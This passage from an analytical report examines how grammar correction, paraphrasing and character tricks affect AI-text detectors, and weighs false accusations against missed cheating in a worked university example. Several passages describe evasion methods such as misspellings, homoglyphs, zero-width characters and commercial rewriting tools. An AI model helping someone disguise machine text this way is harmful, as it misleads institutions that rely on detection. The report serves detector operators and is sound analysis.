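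These editors corrected errors but also changed wording and sentence structure. Park and colleagues measured the effects of different kinds of edit separately for one detector, based on RoBERTa. On a scale from 0 to 1, grammar edits lowered the average score by 0.004, while changes to sentence structure raised it by 0.046. This suggests that a correction does little harm if it leaves the writer's phrasing alone, though results from one detector are limited evidence.

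A language model asked to correct only the grammar may make other changes. Chemaya and Martin (2024), in *Perceptions and detection of AI use in manuscript preparation for academic journals*, asked GPT-3.5 to correct only the grammar of 2,716 published abstracts. Originality.ai, a commercial AI detector, scored the corrected versions much higher than the originals, and at least a quarter of them scored near the maximum. In 24% of cases, the corrected abstract scored higher than one that GPT-3.5 had rewritten in academic language. The higher scores may mean that GPT-3.5 changed more than the grammar, though both it and the detector date from 2023.

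The evidence on Grammarly, a writing assistant, is contradictory. EdSurge's *Can Using a Grammar Checker Set Off AI-Detection Software?* (2024) quotes a university's warning to students that the detector Turnitin could flag text edited with such tools. *Scarlet Cloak and the Forest Adventure*, a preliminary study, found that Grammarly's edits increased false positives, especially for second-language writers. *MixDetect* (2026) describes a program whose estimate of the amount of AI editing in a text rose in 99.5% of cases after Grammarly edited human writing, but that result combines nine kinds of edit, from correction to summarising.

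By contrast, Copyleaks' *Is Grammarly Considered AI-generated Content?* reports that the company's detector still classified all 1,000 human-written essays as human after a grammar checker had changed them. Copyleaks sells both the detector and that checker, so the result needs independent confirmation. The effect also depends on the detector. In *Ability of AI detection tools and humans to accurately identify different forms*, light editing by AI raised the average AI score of human texts from 6.5% to 20.2% on ZeroGPT, but only from 1.6% to 3.0% on Grammarly's own detector.

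The risk for an operator is that the repair step rewrites unaltered human text in a language model's words. Shill and Nandi's results give a rough idea of the trade-off. In RAID, misspelling about 1% of the words lowered detection by one to seven percentage points, depending on the detector, so even perfect correction could recover no more than that. In DetectRL, after a language model had polished human texts, the detectors flagged 5% to 14% of them instead of about 1%. The two collections differ, and polishing changes text more than correction does, but the repair step could still easily do more harm than good.

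Rewriting can also remove the evidence a detector uses. Shill and Nandi tried paraphrasing every text before scoring it to undo an attacker's edits. They made five paraphrases each of 100 human-written and 100 machine-written texts. Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC fell from 0.95 on the unaltered originals to 0.81 on the paraphrases. The paraphrases all had the paraphraser's style, whether a human or a machine had written the original.

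### A worked example with 10,000 essays

Suppose a university receives 10,000 essays. AI wrote 500 of them, and students altered 100 of those 500 to avoid detection. (All figures here are invented.) A repair step raises detection of the altered essays from 30% to 80%, so the university catches 50 more. It also raises the false positive rate from 1% to 3%, so the detector flags 285 of the 9,500 honest essays instead of 95, and 190 more honest writers face an accusation.

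The university therefore accuses almost four more innocent students for each extra guilty one. Suppose it also catches 320 of the 400 unaltered AI essays, with or without the repair. The repair then raises the share of accusations that are false from 21% (95 of 445) to 42% (285 of 685).

More generally, the repair is worth using only if

A × (rise in detection) > w × H × (rise in false positive rate)

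where A is the number of altered guilty texts, H is the number of innocent texts, and w is the number of missed guilty texts that the operator considers as bad as one false accusation. Any loss of detection among unaltered guilty texts counts against the left side. With w = 1, the false positive rate may rise by at most 50/9,500, or about 0.5 percentage points. With w = 10, it may rise by only 0.05 points, which is about five essays.

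Even a small increase in the false positive rate can affect many texts at scale. *Reflective Practice* cites an estimate that a 1% rate would affect 223,500 of the 22.35 million essays that first-year students in the United States write for college.

The operator rarely knows A. If only 20 students had altered their essays, the same repair would catch ten more of them and still lead to accusations against another 190 honest writers.

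The calculation can also strongly favour a repair. Suppose 200 of the honest essays contain invisible characters because the students copied text between programs. If the university uses the log-probability test, and its essays behave like the human texts of Shill and Nandi, the detector will flag about 197 of these 200 essays without cleaning and two with it. Cleaning would protect 195 honest students, even if nobody had tried to cheat.

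### Replace the text, score both versions or ask a person

The simplest option is to give the detector only the repaired text. This suits Unicode cleaning with a short table, which changes few texts by innocent writers and protects those whose text contains stray characters. It suits spelling correction less well, because the detector treats every wrong guess as the writer's own word. In either case, the operator should keep the original so that an accused writer can see what the program changed.

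The operator can also score both versions, but then needs a rule for combining the scores. Suppose the detector flags 1% of innocent texts before repair and 3% after. Flagging a text if either score is too high produces false alarms on 3% to 4% of innocent texts, depending on how much the two groups overlap. Flagging it only if both scores are too high keeps false alarms at 1% or less, but the detector then catches at most the 30% of altered essays that it caught without repair.

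The either-score rule can still be useful if the operator makes both thresholds stricter until the combined rate is acceptable, but it is a poor choice for invisible characters. The log-probability test would still flag almost every innocent text that contained them, because the original would fail even when the cleaned version passed. A trained detector could instead use the difference between the two versions as evidence. Shill and Nandi cite one that does this, though we can't tell from its design how much cleaning alone contributes.

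The operator can also flag suspicious characters for a person to review. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* notes that a program can easily find homoglyphs by analysing the Unicode characters. A Cyrillic letter inside an English word is less likely to be accidental than a zero-width space, so the reviewer should see which characters the program found and where. Neither character proves that AI wrote the text.

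Suppose such characters appear in 95 of the example's unaltered essays and all 100 of the altered ones. At five minutes each, reviewing these 195 essays takes about 16 hours. A university could probably spare that time, but a mail provider could not check millions of messages this way. Flagging also doesn't work for typos, because they appear in most people's writing.

A reviewer needs more than the detector's score. Karr and colleagues recommend looking at drafts, the revision history, any AI use the writer disclosed and the writer's explanation of the work. They also found that Pangram and GPTZero missed more than 96% of AI-written abstracts that had been disguised with a commercial rewriting tool. An honest student who used AI to polish an essay may therefore be more likely to be accused than one who had AI write it and then disguised the result.
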